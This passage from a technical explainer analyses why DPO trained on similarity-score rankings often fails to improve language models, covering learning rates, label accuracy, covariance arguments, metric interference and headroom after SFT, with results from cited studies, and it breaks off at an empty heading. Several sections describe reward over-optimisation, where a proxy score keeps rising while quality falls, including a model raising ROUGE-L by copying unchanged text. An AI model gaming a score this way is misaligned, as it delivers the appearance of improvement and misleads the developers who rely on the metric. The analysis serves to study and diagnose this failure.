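The easiest remedy is to train less. Yamamoto and Kawahara measured its effect on an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model already trained on a collection of stories and articles. They sampled the model's answers to questions about these texts, paired each with the correct answer, and applied DPO at three learning rates. Before DPO, the model answered 56.2% of multiple-choice questions correctly.

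| Learning rate | Best checkpoint | After all the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| $1\times10^{-6}$ | 52.8% | 47.0% |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 56.0% | 54.6% |
| $2.5\times10^{-7}$ | 56.5% | 56.3% |

Quartering the learning rate reduced the late decline from 5.8 points to 0.3. It did not produce a gain, because results varied between random seeds by more than the difference between 56.2% and 56.5%.

Yamamoto and Kawahara treat early stopping and a lower learning rate as interchangeable because they take the total change to the parameters to be proportional to the rate times the number of steps. Their figures fit this only loosely. At the highest rate, the best checkpoint came after a quarter of the data and scored 52.8%, while a full pass at a quarter of that rate scored 56.3%. Smaller steps seem to have done less harm for the same total change.

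Early stopping also needs a signal for when to stop. The loss on held-out pairs can give that signal too late, because in Chen and colleagues' experiment the win rate was already falling while that loss still improved. A chosen reward that turns negative is a warning that takes little compute to check. Generating answers to validation inputs at each checkpoint and scoring them is slower, but it measures the text that the model writes.

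Yamamoto and Kawahara got their real improvement by changing the labels. About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed from the chosen ones only in style. When the researchers reversed the preference in those pairs and weighted them so that the differences in style cancelled out, the best checkpoint reached 59.2%.

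## When the similarity score and the test reward different things

Better labels helped Yamamoto and Kawahara's model more than gentler training did. When DPO uses similarity rankings, every label comes from the similarity score, so the gain depends on how closely that score matches the quality the test measures. A weak match can explain a small gain but not, by itself, a model that gets worse.

### How often a weak score picks the better output

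Let $s(y)$ be an output's similarity score and $q(y)$ its quality as the test measures it. DPO only compares outputs for the same input, so the relevant correlation $\rho$ is between $s$ and $q$ across the outputs that the SFT model samples for one input.

Suppose that $s$ and $q$ follow a joint normal distribution. For two random outputs, the difference in score and the difference in quality then also have correlation $\rho$, and the label is right when both differences have the same sign. The probability of this is

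$$P(\text{correct label}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

At a correlation of 0.3, the score labels 60% of random pairs correctly, which is not much better than a coin toss.

Pairing the best-scoring output with the worst makes the preferred output more likely to be the better one. If score $s$ and quality $q$ are both measured in standard deviations from their means, an output with score $s$ has an expected quality of $\rho s$. The expected gap in quality is therefore $\rho$ times the expected gap in score. For four samples, the expected gap in score is 2.06 standard deviations. The table gives the results under the normal model.

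| Correlation | Random pairs labelled correctly | Best and worst of four labelled correctly | Expected quality gap between best and worst of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 56% | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 67% | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 79% | 1.03 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 89% | 1.44 |

More samples make the label even more accurate. With 32 samples and a correlation of 0.3, it is right about 82% of the time. But the score also overrates the chosen output by more. The highest-scoring of 32 samples has an expected score 2.07 standard deviations above average, while its expected quality is only 0.62 above.

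### Why a weak score should shrink the gain, not reverse it

The ideal solution to the trade-off between reward and drift multiplies the frozen model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. With the similarity score as the reward and $t$ in place of $1/\beta$, it becomes

$$\pi_t(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{t\,s(y)}}{Z_t(x)}$$

A larger $t$ means stronger optimisation. The derivative of $\log \pi_t$ with respect to $t$ is $s(y)$ minus its current average, so the average quality changes at the rate

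$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_t[q] = \sum_y q(y)\,\pi_t(y\mid x)\,\big(s(y)-\mathbb{E}_t[s]\big) = \mathrm{Cov}_t(q,s)$$

Putting $s$ in place of $q$ gives the variance of the score, which is never negative, so the average score never falls. Average quality rises as long as its covariance with the score is positive.

Under the normal model, the covariance between score and quality never changes, so average quality rises by $\rho$ standard deviations for each standard deviation the average score rises, and it never peaks. At a given KL divergence from the frozen model, quality has risen by $\rho\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ standard deviations. For example, at a divergence of 2 and a correlation $\rho$ of 0.3, the average score has risen by 2 standard deviations and quality by 0.6.

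DPO does not follow this formula exactly, because it does not use the size of the scores and has no finite optimum when the labels never vary. But reweighting outputs by any increasing function of the score also cannot lower average quality, as long as higher-scoring outputs are, on average, at least as good as lower-scoring ones.

A weak positive correlation is therefore a good explanation for a gain too small for the test to detect, but a drop needs a different explanation. The covariance may be negative for some inputs, or become negative during training. The update may change the model in ways that do not resemble this reweighting, as in likelihood displacement. Test inputs may differ from training inputs, or the test may use greedy decoding, whose single output can get worse even while the average over samples improves. The drop may also be noise.

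### How the covariance can change sign

Optimisation can turn a useful score into a harmful one. Suppose that, for some input, half of a model's outputs are poor and score 0.2, 49% are good and score 0.6, and 1% are wrong but score 0.9 because they closely match the reference answer's wording. If quality is 1 for a good output and 0 for the others, the correlation between score and quality is 0.94.

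| Strength of optimisation, $t$ | Average score | Poor | Good | Wrong but close in wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| 6 | 0.60 | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.68 | 1% | 70% | 29% |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0% | 11% | 89% |

At first, most of the change comes from good outputs replacing poor ones. Quality peaks at a $t$ of about 6, when the average score equals that of a good output. After that, the covariance is negative and further training makes the wrong outputs more likely. A common DPO setting, a $\beta$ of 0.1, corresponds to a $t$ of 10, which is past the peak. The initial correlation doesn't show this risk, because the outputs that cause the harm are too rare to affect it.

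The ibuprofen sentence without "not" is an output of this kind. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, measured how badly sentence embeddings handle such cases. They used data from online platforms where people write opinions and rate those of others. Given a participant's statement and two others the participant had rated, cosine similarity identified the preferred one 58% to 65% of the time, depending on the embedding model. They then had GPT-4o write 875 cases in which one statement expressed the participant's opinion in different words and the other expressed the opposite opinion in much the same words. Accuracy dropped to 48% for the best of the four embedding models and to 27%, 8% and 6% for the others.

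Blair and colleagues explain this by dividing the difference between two cosine similarities into a part that reflects stance and a part that reflects wording and style. People who agree often use similar words, so the two parts usually have the same sign. When the signs differ, the wording part tends to be larger. An SFT model would produce pairs like the artificial ones if it sometimes nearly copied the reference answer but changed one crucial word. The experiment cannot show how common such pairs are, because GPT-4o wrote the artificial pairs to be difficult.

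### Agreement among outputs for the same input

Researchers often validate a metric by checking whether it ranks whole systems as people do. Averaging over a test set cancels many errors in the individual scores, so a metric can rank systems well and single outputs badly. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports both kinds of agreement for translations from a 2023 competition. COMET agreed with human judges on which of two systems was better in 88.5% of cases for English to German and 93.3% for English to Chinese. For single translations, its rank correlation with the human scores was only 0.27 and 0.29, respectively.

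Even a correlation over single translations can mislead if it mixes different source sentences. Easy sentences get good translations and high scores, and hard ones get bad translations and low scores, so the scores can correlate with quality even if the metric can't tell which of two translations of the same sentence is better. In a separate 2024 paper on high-quality translations, Agrawal and colleagues found that metrics distinguish poorly between translations of the same source. The metrics did worst when the translations were all good and differed little, as is usual after successful SFT.

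Stiennon and colleagues found a similar decline for summaries. ROUGE agreed with human raters on about 57% of pairs written by their supervised models, a correlation of 0.22 under the normal model. Agreement was about 50%, a correlation of zero, on pairs written by their model trained on human feedback. A score that is informative about a weak model's outputs can therefore be useless for a better model's. Perhaps the better summaries all covered the main points, so the remaining differences in overlap reflected only word choice.

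BLEU did much better in a test on chatbot answers. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. They had other language models write reference answers, then checked how often each score picked the answer the user had preferred.

| Method of choosing | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
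| Longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references by different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |

Under the normal model, 74.2% agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.69. With a single reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, BLEU's agreement still exceeded 72%, close to that of a model trained on human preferences. The quality of the reference mattered greatly, and with references by the smallest model, BLEU was less accurate than always choosing the longer answer.

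Agreement was high on writing and code but low on mathematics and reasoning. Chang and colleagues suggest that equivalent mathematical expressions can look quite different, and that their version of BLEU may do a poor job of splitting equations and text in languages written without spaces into words.

These figures probably overstate how well BLEU would rank samples from a single SFT model. The two answers in each pair came from different chatbots, which often differ clearly in quality, and Chang and colleagues excluded pairs that users judged to be ties.

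### BLEU as a training reward

The training results in *BLEUBERI* are the best evidence against blaming a missing gain on the crudeness of the score. Chang and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. In their setup, the model writes eight answers to each prompt, and the program scores each answer, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive results more probable and those with negative results less probable, and the model then writes new answers.

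The training set contained 5,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, on which the model's initial answers had the lowest BLEU scores. About half of the reference answers in the larger pool came from people and the rest from language models. For comparison, Chang and colleagues trained the same models with other rewards and with SFT on the same reference answers. The figures are averages over four benchmarks in which GPT-4.1 mini judged the answers.

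| Model | Before | Random reward | BLEU reward | Reward model | SFT, one pass | SFT, as many steps as GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 35.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 | 40.0 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 25.8 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 32.2 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after SFT | 29.1 | Not tested | 32.2 | 31.6 | 33.2 | 32.1 |

Training with BLEU improved all three models on a measure quite unlike BLEU. For the larger Qwen model, the gain was almost 90% of that from training with the reward model. Random rewards barely helped that model and harmed the smaller one, so the improvement did not come from the training procedure alone. Two of the researchers also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. They rated the BLEU-trained model's answer as equal to or better than the reward-trained model's in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases.

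The results support the covariance argument, since a score that agrees with people on most pairs should produce a gain, but they give less reason to use the BLEU reward after SFT. With the same number of steps, SFT matched or beat the BLEU reward on both Qwen models. Llama, the only model in the table that had already been through SFT on this kind of data, improved more from another pass of SFT on the 5,000 prompts than from the BLEU reward. BLEU seems to be an effective way to learn from reference answers, but this experiment does not show that it adds much to what SFT can learn from them.

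Agreement with users was also not enough to predict the result of training. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, Chang and colleagues trained the larger Qwen model on references from different sources. References by Claude gave an average of 42.4, and the dataset's own references gave 45.3. References by Gemini gave 34.6, almost exactly where the model had started, although BLEU with Gemini's references had agreed with users on 69.5% of pairs. This may be because Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens while training limited the model's answers to 512, so BLEU's penalty for short answers would often have applied.

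The choice of prompts mattered as much. Training on the 1,000 prompts with the lowest initial BLEU scores gave the result of 45.3, while training on the 1,000 with the highest gave 33.4, slightly below the starting point.

After training, the larger Qwen model also began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!". Reweighting outputs by their BLEU scores would hardly have favoured that opening, since fewer than 1% of the references began with it. Chang and colleagues think that GRPO amplified a slight tendency left over from pretraining.

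### When the score rises and quality falls

The simplest way to optimise a score is best-of-$N$ sampling, which requires no training. A program samples $N$ outputs for an input and keeps the one with the highest score, so a larger $N$ means stronger optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues applied this method to summaries, using ROUGE and their own reward models as scores, and asked people to judge the results. As $N$ grew, summaries chosen with ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower level of quality, than those chosen with the reward models.

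The model's parameters never changed, so neither likelihood displacement nor memorised pairs can explain the result. The cause must be how ROUGE ranks the highest-scoring summaries. Under the normal model, quality would have kept rising slowly as $N$ increased, so the relation between ROUGE and quality must weaken or reverse at the top of the range.

*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear case of a test result falling after training. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO, using ROUGE-L against a reference answer as the reward. On two tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, so a 50% win rate would mean no change. The third task measured label accuracy with macro-F1, which averages performance over the categories.

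| Task | ROUGE-L before | ROUGE-L after | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revising a paragraph of a scientific paper | 56.4 | 77.2 | Preferred in 40.8% of comparisons |
| Answering medical questions | 18.5 | 26.9 | Preferred in 46.7% of comparisons |
| Reviewing contracts | 38.1 | 76.4 | Macro-F1 rose from 68.1 to 73.4 |

Training raised ROUGE-L on all three tasks, as intended, but quality fell on two of them. On the paragraph task, the reward and the test used the same reference, an expert's revision. ROUGE-L measured overlap with the whole revision, while the judge decided which answer better reflected the expert's changes. An expert's revision usually keeps much of the original paragraph, so a model can raise its overlap by copying unchanged text as well as by making the right edits. In contract review, answers follow a fixed format and contain labels that are either right or wrong,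 so closer overlap should usually mean more correct labels.

ROUGE may not be the only cause of the poor results. When Xu and colleagues trained the model with SFT on the same references, judges preferred it to the original in only 43.1% of paragraph revisions and 49.7% of medical answers. Moving a capable model towards the wording of these references seems to harm it, whether the training uses SFT or ROUGE. A reward based on how probable the reference answer became after the model's own reasoning, combined with checks on the final answer, did much better, winning 63.7% of comparisons on the paragraph task while raising ROUGE-L only to 61.7.

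Over-optimisation occurs when a proxy score keeps rising after true quality has started to fall. It can occur even when the proxy is very good. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model against one reward model, the proxy, and measured its quality with another. Before fine-tuning, the proxy agreed with the second reward model on 73.6% of pairs. The main experiment used a fine-tuned proxy that agreed on 85.7%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.90 under the normal model.

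With GRPO, quality peaked at 1.27 above its starting value, at a KL divergence of 39. With PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, it peaked at 1.20 above, at a divergence of 27. In both cases the proxy's score kept rising while quality declined. The paper's remedy, which changes the reward to allow for errors in the proxy, raised the peak to 1.43, but quality still declined afterwards.

These large divergences help explain why a correlation of 0.90 did so little to prevent the decline. At a divergence of 27, under the normal model, the average output would score about seven standard deviations above the frozen model's average. The frozen model practically never writes such texts, so agreement measured on ordinary outputs is almost no evidence of agreement on them. However, the decline was measured with a second reward model, and people might have placed the peak elsewhere.

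Over-optimisation can happen without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained with DPO and two related methods also get worse as they move away from the frozen model, often before one full pass through the data. The stored labels act as the proxy, and the implicit reward that the model learns from them can be inaccurate for texts that aren't in any pair.

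### Scores that compare meaning

If shared wording is the problem, a score based on meaning should help. Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, compared scores based on wording with scores based on meaning. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to explain answers to questions from the Italian medical-school entrance exam. After further pretraining on textbooks and SFT on tutors' explanations, they applied GRPO with different rewards for similarity to the tutor's text. The embedding reward used the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings, minus the similarity to an average explanation. Three language models then compared the resulting explanations on held-out questions.

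Each model gets an Elo rating from the comparisons, on a scale from chess where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Pretraining on textbooks and SFT | 1,484.7 |
| The same, then GRPO with a language model's judgement | 1,480.6 |
| The same, then GRPO with ROUGE-L | 1,507.1 |
| The same, then GRPO with embeddings and ROUGE-L | 1,542.3 |
| The same, then GRPO with embeddings | 1,554.4 |

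The rating implies that the embedding model would win about 60% of comparisons with the SFT model and 57% with the ROUGE-L model. The ROUGE-L model also improved on the SFT model, but its expected win rate was only 53%. ROUGE-L is a weak but useful score, so its gain was smaller but still positive, as expected from the covariance argument.

The similarity score was one of four rewards that Pappone and colleagues added together. The other three were for a correct final answer, the required format and the presence of written reasoning. No run used those three alone, so their contribution is uncertain. However, a version that combined them with a language model's judgement instead of the similarity score did no better than SFT, which suggests that they did little for the explanations by themselves. The choice of score barely affected accuracy, which was 58.1% with embeddings and 58.0% with ROUGE-L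 or the language model's judgement. A test of accuracy would therefore have missed the difference that the judges saw.

A study of Tibetan shows how the choice of test can reverse the result. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Qwen3-4B. One had a short round of SFT on 5,000 examples, then GRPO with an embedding reward on the remaining data. The other had SFT on all the data. GPT-5.2 judged pairs of outputs and was not told which model had produced them.

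| Task and measure | SFT on all the data | Short SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines: ROUGE-L | 0.310 | 0.253 |
| Headlines: embedding similarity | 0.650 | 0.640 |
| Headlines: preferred by the judge | 35.1% | 51.2% |
| Translation: BLEU | 0.601 | 0.452 |
| Translation: embedding similarity | 0.828 | 0.716 |
| Translation: preferred by the judge | 59.2% | 33.5% |

A researcher who used ROUGE-L to choose between the headline models would reject the one the judge preferred. An article can have many good headlines, and one that differs from the reference scores lower on overlap but isn't necessarily worse. Translations have less room to differ from the reference, and all three measures favoured SFT on that task. The reference-based metrics were therefore misleading for headlines but not for translation, even though the same researchers trained the same base model with the same two methods.

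Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tried BLEU as a reward for translation, and it produced a lower embedding similarity than the embedding reward did (0.638 against 0.716). This is weak evidence against BLEU, because the other model was trained on the same score used in the test. When they rewarded BLEU and embedding similarity together but omitted a check on the output's language, embedding similarity fell from 0.559 before GRPO to 0.231 after it. Mismatch cannot explain this fall, because embedding similarity was one of the rewards. The fall points to a fault in the training or to conflicting rewards, and not just to a poor choice of score.

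### Metrics that share their errors

Testing a model on a different metric from the one used in training is a sensible precaution, but the two metrics may make the same mistakes. Suppose the training score is $s = q + e$ and the test metric is $s' = q + e'$, where the errors $e$ and $e'$ are unrelated to quality. As optimisation of $s$ begins, the test metric rises at the rate

$$\mathrm{Cov}(s',s) = \mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Cov}(e',e)$$

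while quality rises at the rate $\mathrm{Var}(q)$. If quality has a variance of 1, each error has a variance of 3, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the test metric rises 2.5 times as fast as quality. In that case, 60% of the apparent improvement is shared error.

Pombal and colleagues named this problem metric interference in 2025. It arises when developers use the same metric, or related ones, both to build a system and to evaluate it. BLEURT, COMET and xCOMET are related because all three were trained on human ratings. A rise in COMET after training on BLEURT rankings is therefore weaker evidence of improvement than it appears. The two scores can still move in opposite directions, as they did when Yang and colleagues' model began to repeat itself.

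Metrics also tend to fail on unusual outputs. Zouhar and colleagues tested COMET on deliberately bad translations from English, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1. A competing system's Russian translations averaged 0.85. Replacing them with the same system's Ukrainian translations lowered the average only to 0.80, although every sentence was in the wrong language. Fluent Russian sentences unrelated to the source averaged 0.46, and empty translations averaged 0.32. COMET had learned from ratings of real translations, which rarely contain such errors. Zouhar and colleagues recommend identifying the language of each output, scoring empty outputs as zero, and adding a metric such as BLEU or chrF.

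The same checks are useful before ranking samples for DPO. Without them, an SFT model that sometimes answers in the wrong language could supply chosen outputs that BLEU would have scored near zero.

### From reinforcement learning to DPO

Five of these results come from reinforcement learning: BLEU on chatbot tasks, ROUGE-L on paragraph revision and medical questions, the comparison of reward models, the Italian explanations and the Tibetan experiments. They only partly apply to DPO because GRPO and PPO, unlike standard DPO, repeatedly score new outputs from the current model.

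Scoring new samples during training makes a faulty score easier to exploit. In the example with three kinds of output, only 1% of the initial samples were wrong but close in wording. A DPO dataset with four samples per input would contain such an output for about 4% of inputs. Reinforcement learning would reward these outputs each time they were sampled, which would happen more often as they became more common. DPO on a fixed set of pairs cannot find an exploit that the SFT model never produced, so it should be less vulnerable to rare errors in the score.

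DPO has a different risk because it trains on fixed pairs. In reinforcement learning, when a model drifts towards text that scores badly, the next round of scoring corrects it. DPO doesn't score new outputs during training, so the model may drift towards text that is bad by every measure, including the score used to rank the pairs. A large drop in that score is therefore more likely to come from the DPO update than from a mismatch between the score and the test.

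GRPO also uses the size of the scores, whereas DPO uses only their order. GRPO gives little weight to an output that scores only slightly above its group's average, unless the whole group has nearly equal scores. A score with small random errors could therefore work acceptably as a reward in GRPO but still produce many bad labels for DPO, unless the two outputs in each pair must differ by a minimum score.

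The finding about how well a score tracks quality among outputs for the same input transfers most directly, because it does not depend on the training method. The drop in agreement from 57% to 50% that Stiennon and colleagues found would affect DPO and reinforcement learning alike. A score that produced useful pairs from the SFT model may also stop doing so in a second round, when the samples come from a model that has already improved.

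## When supervised fine-tuning leaves little to gain

DPO can also fail to improve a model because SFT has already achieved most of the possible gain. SFT maximises the probability of the reference answers, and DPO with a similarity score then favours outputs that resemble those same answers. When headroom (the improvement in the test metric still attainable after SFT) is small, DPO can work as intended and still raise the test score by too little to notice. How much the two stages overlap depends mainly on where the chosen outputs come from.

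### Reference answers as chosen outputs

The overlap is greatest when the reference answer is the chosen output and a sample from the model is the rejected one. Pan and colleagues derived the model that minimises the DPO loss when chosen outputs come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected ones come, independently, from $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

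If the rejected outputs come from the frozen model $\pi_0$ and $\beta$ is 1, $\pi_0$ cancels. The best model is then $\pi_w$, the distribution of the reference answers, which is also the target of SFT. If SFT has already reached this target, the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_0$ is one for every text, and DPO has nothing to change at any value of $\beta$. Otherwise, a small $\beta$ exaggerates the remaining differences. For example, if a text is twice as common among the reference answers as among the samples, a $\beta$ of 0.1 multiplies its probability by 1,024 relative to texts that are equally common in both.

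Pan and colleagues also studied the path that training takes. In their setting the chosen answers stay fixed, while the program draws a new rejected output from the current model at every step. The average push on the rejected outputs is then zero, because the probabilities of all possible texts always sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

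Only the push on the chosen answers remains, plus a smaller term that comes from the changing weights of the pairs. Near zero, the function $\sigma(z)$ is close to the straight line $\tfrac12+\tfrac z4$, and with this approximation the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)\Big)$$

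In this setting, DPO is approximately SFT on the chosen answers with a penalty for moving away from the frozen model.

The result assumes that the chosen and rejected outputs are independent draws for each input, that the rejected ones come from the current model, and that $\beta$ is small enough to keep the margins near zero. As the margins move away from zero, the linear approximation gradually becomes less accurate. At a margin of 1.4, it gives a pair a weight of 0.15, while the true weight is 0.20.

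Standard DPO, which samples its rejected outputs once in advance, meets these conditions only at the first step. At that step, every margin is zero and the samples come from the current model, so the average gradient is exactly $\beta/2$ times the SFT gradient. As training changes the model, the stored samples no longer match its output. Their gradient terms then stop averaging to zero, and DPO begins to have effects that SFT does not, including the suppression that causes likelihood displacement.

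To test the prediction, Pan and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters that had undergone SFT but not preference training. They took the best available answer to each prompt in two datasets and used it either for more SFT or as the fixed chosen output in online DPO. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 (win rate) | IFEval (following instructions) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
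|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 74.3% | 76.8% |
| Open Assistant 2, more SFT | 18.7% | 71.5% | 78.7% |
| Open Assistant 2, online DPO | 19.0% | 71.8% | 78.6% |
| UltraFeedback, more SFT | 35.8% | 74.1% | 79.5% |
| UltraFeedback, online DPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 79.7% |

The two methods gave nearly the same results on both datasets. Both also raised the win rate substantially, so the experiment supports the equivalence but doesn't show a case where little was left to gain. The prompts were new to the model, and many of the answers were better than its own. When the chosen outputs are reference answers already used in SFT, the equivalence implies that DPO resembles another training pass over the same data.

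### Ranked samples from the same model

The equivalence does not hold when both outputs come from the model and a similarity score ranks them. For two random samples per input, the average first step moves the parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[(2F(y)-1)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $F(y)$ is the share of samples that score lower than $y$. Training pushes up outputs that score above the median and pushes down the rest. The reference answer affects this step only through the ranking.

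Such a ranking can add something even to a perfect SFT model. SFT teaches a model to reproduce the whole range of answers that people write, while average similarity is highest for one answer that resembles as many of them as possible. Suppose that 40% of people would give answer A to some question, 30% would give B and 30% would give C. B and C are near-paraphrases with a similarity of 0.8, A has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them, and an exact match scores 1. An SFT model that has learned these percentages gets the following average scores against a randomly chosen person's answer:

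| Output | Average score |
|---|---|
| A random sample | 0.58 |
| Always A, as under greedy decoding | 0.52 |
| Always B or always C | 0.62 |
| The best of eight samples, chosen by looking at the person's answer | 0.99 |

Greedy decoding produces A if the three answers begin with different words. Training on similarity rankings could move the model towards B or C and gain at most 0.10 over greedy decoding, because no fixed answer scores above 0.62. A model that sees only the question cannot reach 0.99.

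Greedy decoding does worse than sampling in this example, but it usually does better in translation and summarisation, because the most probable tokens tend to form phrases that many people would use. Testing the SFT model with greedy decoding therefore already includes part of the gain that DPO could bring by making the output less varied.

### Estimating headroom

Suppose that an SFT model's samples average 0.60 on held-out inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.07 among samples for the same input, and that greedy decoding scores 0.64. If the scores are roughly normal, the best of eight samples scores about 0.70, which is 0.10 above the sample average. If DPO closes half of that gap, the new sample average of 0.65 is only 0.01 above the SFT model's greedy score.

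The trained model may also do better under greedy decoding than under sampling. That advantage shrinks as training concentrates probability on fewer outputs, and it disappears if the model always produces the same text. If the advantage is between zero and its original 0.04, the gain in a greedy test is between 0.01 and 0.05.

Even 0.70 overstates what is attainable, because the program finds the best sample by comparing each one with the reference answer. Part of the match comes from wording that no model could predict from the prompt, such as "begin" where another writer would have put "start". The estimate also grows with the number of samples, so the best of 32 from the same model would score about 0.74.

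A researcher can measure this luck on a dataset with two independent reference answers per input by picking the best of the eight samples using the first reference and scoring it against the second. If the samples' scores against the two references have a correlation of 0.4 for the same input, the selected sample averages $0.60+0.4\times0.10=0.64$ on the second, which is no better than greedy decoding.

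When a dataset has only one reference answer per input, as most do, the minimum Bayes risk output (the sample most similar to the other samples) gives a fairer estimate of headroom than the best of eight. The program selects this output without using the reference answer, which serves only to score it afterwards, so the model could learn to write such a text from the input alone. If the output scores 0.65, the samples provide evidence of about 0.01 of headroom over greedy decoding. In the French translation experiment described earlier, this kind of selection gained only 0.4 BLEURT points, and DPO then gained nothing.

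This estimate can also be too low. If an SFT model consistently writes summaries that are too short, minimum Bayes risk selects a short one, because it picks the sample most similar to the others. A ranking against reference answers would place the longer samples higher on most inputs and could train the model to write more. It is safer to treat the two estimates as one cautious and one generous than to treat either as a limit.

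DPO also needs room for improvement on inputs that SFT did not use. A model that has memorised its reference answers can reproduce them almost exactly on its training inputs, leaving little to improve there, and still answer new inputs poorly. Preference pairs sampled on those training inputs then contain few of the mistakes that matter in the test.

### Sonnets with too few poems

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) tested DPO after SFT with very little data. They trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to continue a Shakespeare sonnet from its first three lines. They had 131 sonnets for training, 12 for development and 12 for testing. The chosen output was always Shakespeare's own continuation.

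To find rejected outputs, they sampled ten continuations per sonnet, kept those with a chrF score between 60 and 90, and took the lowest. They built three sets of pairs:

| Sonnets used for pairs | Pairs | Best chrF after DPO | Change from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 131 sonnets already used for SFT | 97 | 41.94 | +0.19 |
| A half of them held back from SFT | 65 | 41.74 | +0.28 |
| The same half, with five rejected outputs per sonnet | 325 | 41.46 | 0 |

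With the third set, the best checkpoint was the model before DPO. Feng and Yang attribute this to the repetition of 65 prompts with only slightly different rejected outputs.

chrF served only as a filter here. It never decided which of two samples was better, so the experiment does not test similarity rankings of a model's own outputs. It is much closer to the setting in which DPO resembles SFT on the chosen answers. Feng and Yang themselves suggest that DPO on the first set mostly reinforced what the model had already learned. SFT could make as many as 30 passes over the sonnets.

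The second set had the largest gain, but it also introduced poems that SFT had not used. The results imply that SFT on all 131 sonnets scored 41.75. SFT on half of them followed by DPO on the other half scored 41.74. Holding sonnets back for DPO apparently gave no better score than using them for SFT.

None of these differences is reliable. Feng and Yang scored the models on the 12 development sonnets and reported the best checkpoint on the same sonnets, which favours DPO because it had several chances to beat the starting model. When they generated from the SFT model with 20 random seeds, its score had a standard deviation of 0.28, as large as the biggest gain from DPO. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 improved the SFT model's average score by 0.57, twice that gain, with no further training.

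At the filtering step, every sonnet in the held-back half produced samples that scored at least 60, while continuations of the development sonnets averaged about 42. Feng and Yang probably calculated the two sets of scores differently, but they do not explain how.

### A task with two possible answers

In the same study, Feng and Yang trained GPT-2 on 283,011 pairs of Quora questions to decide whether the questions in each pair mean the same thing. For DPO, the correct label was the chosen output and the wrong label was the rejected one.

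| Training | Best accuracy on development data |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| Three passes of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| Nine passes of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

DPO without SFT did almost as well as SFT because the two losses are nearly the same here. With only two labels, raising one label's probability lowers the other's. If $z$ is the log-odds of the correct label, the SFT loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$. The DPO loss, in the form that Feng and Yang print, omits the frozen model and equals $-\log\sigma(\beta z)$, which is the SFT loss with $z$ scaled by $\beta$. Including the frozen model would only subtract each example's starting value of $z$ from its current value.

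DPO after nine passes of SFT gained 0.18 points, or about 73 of the 40,430 development examples. Feng and Yang ran each setting once, selected checkpoints on the development data, and do not treat the differences as statistically significant. In an earlier search, DPO from the same SFT checkpoint, with what appear to be the same settings, reached only 89.75%, below SFT alone.

They also repeated the comparison with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. SFT with LoRA reached 87.70%, and DPO raised this to 88.48%. This 0.78-point gain, from a single run, is four times the gain after full fine-tuning, as one would expect if the weaker SFT model had left more room for improvement.

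### Code completion with imitation alone

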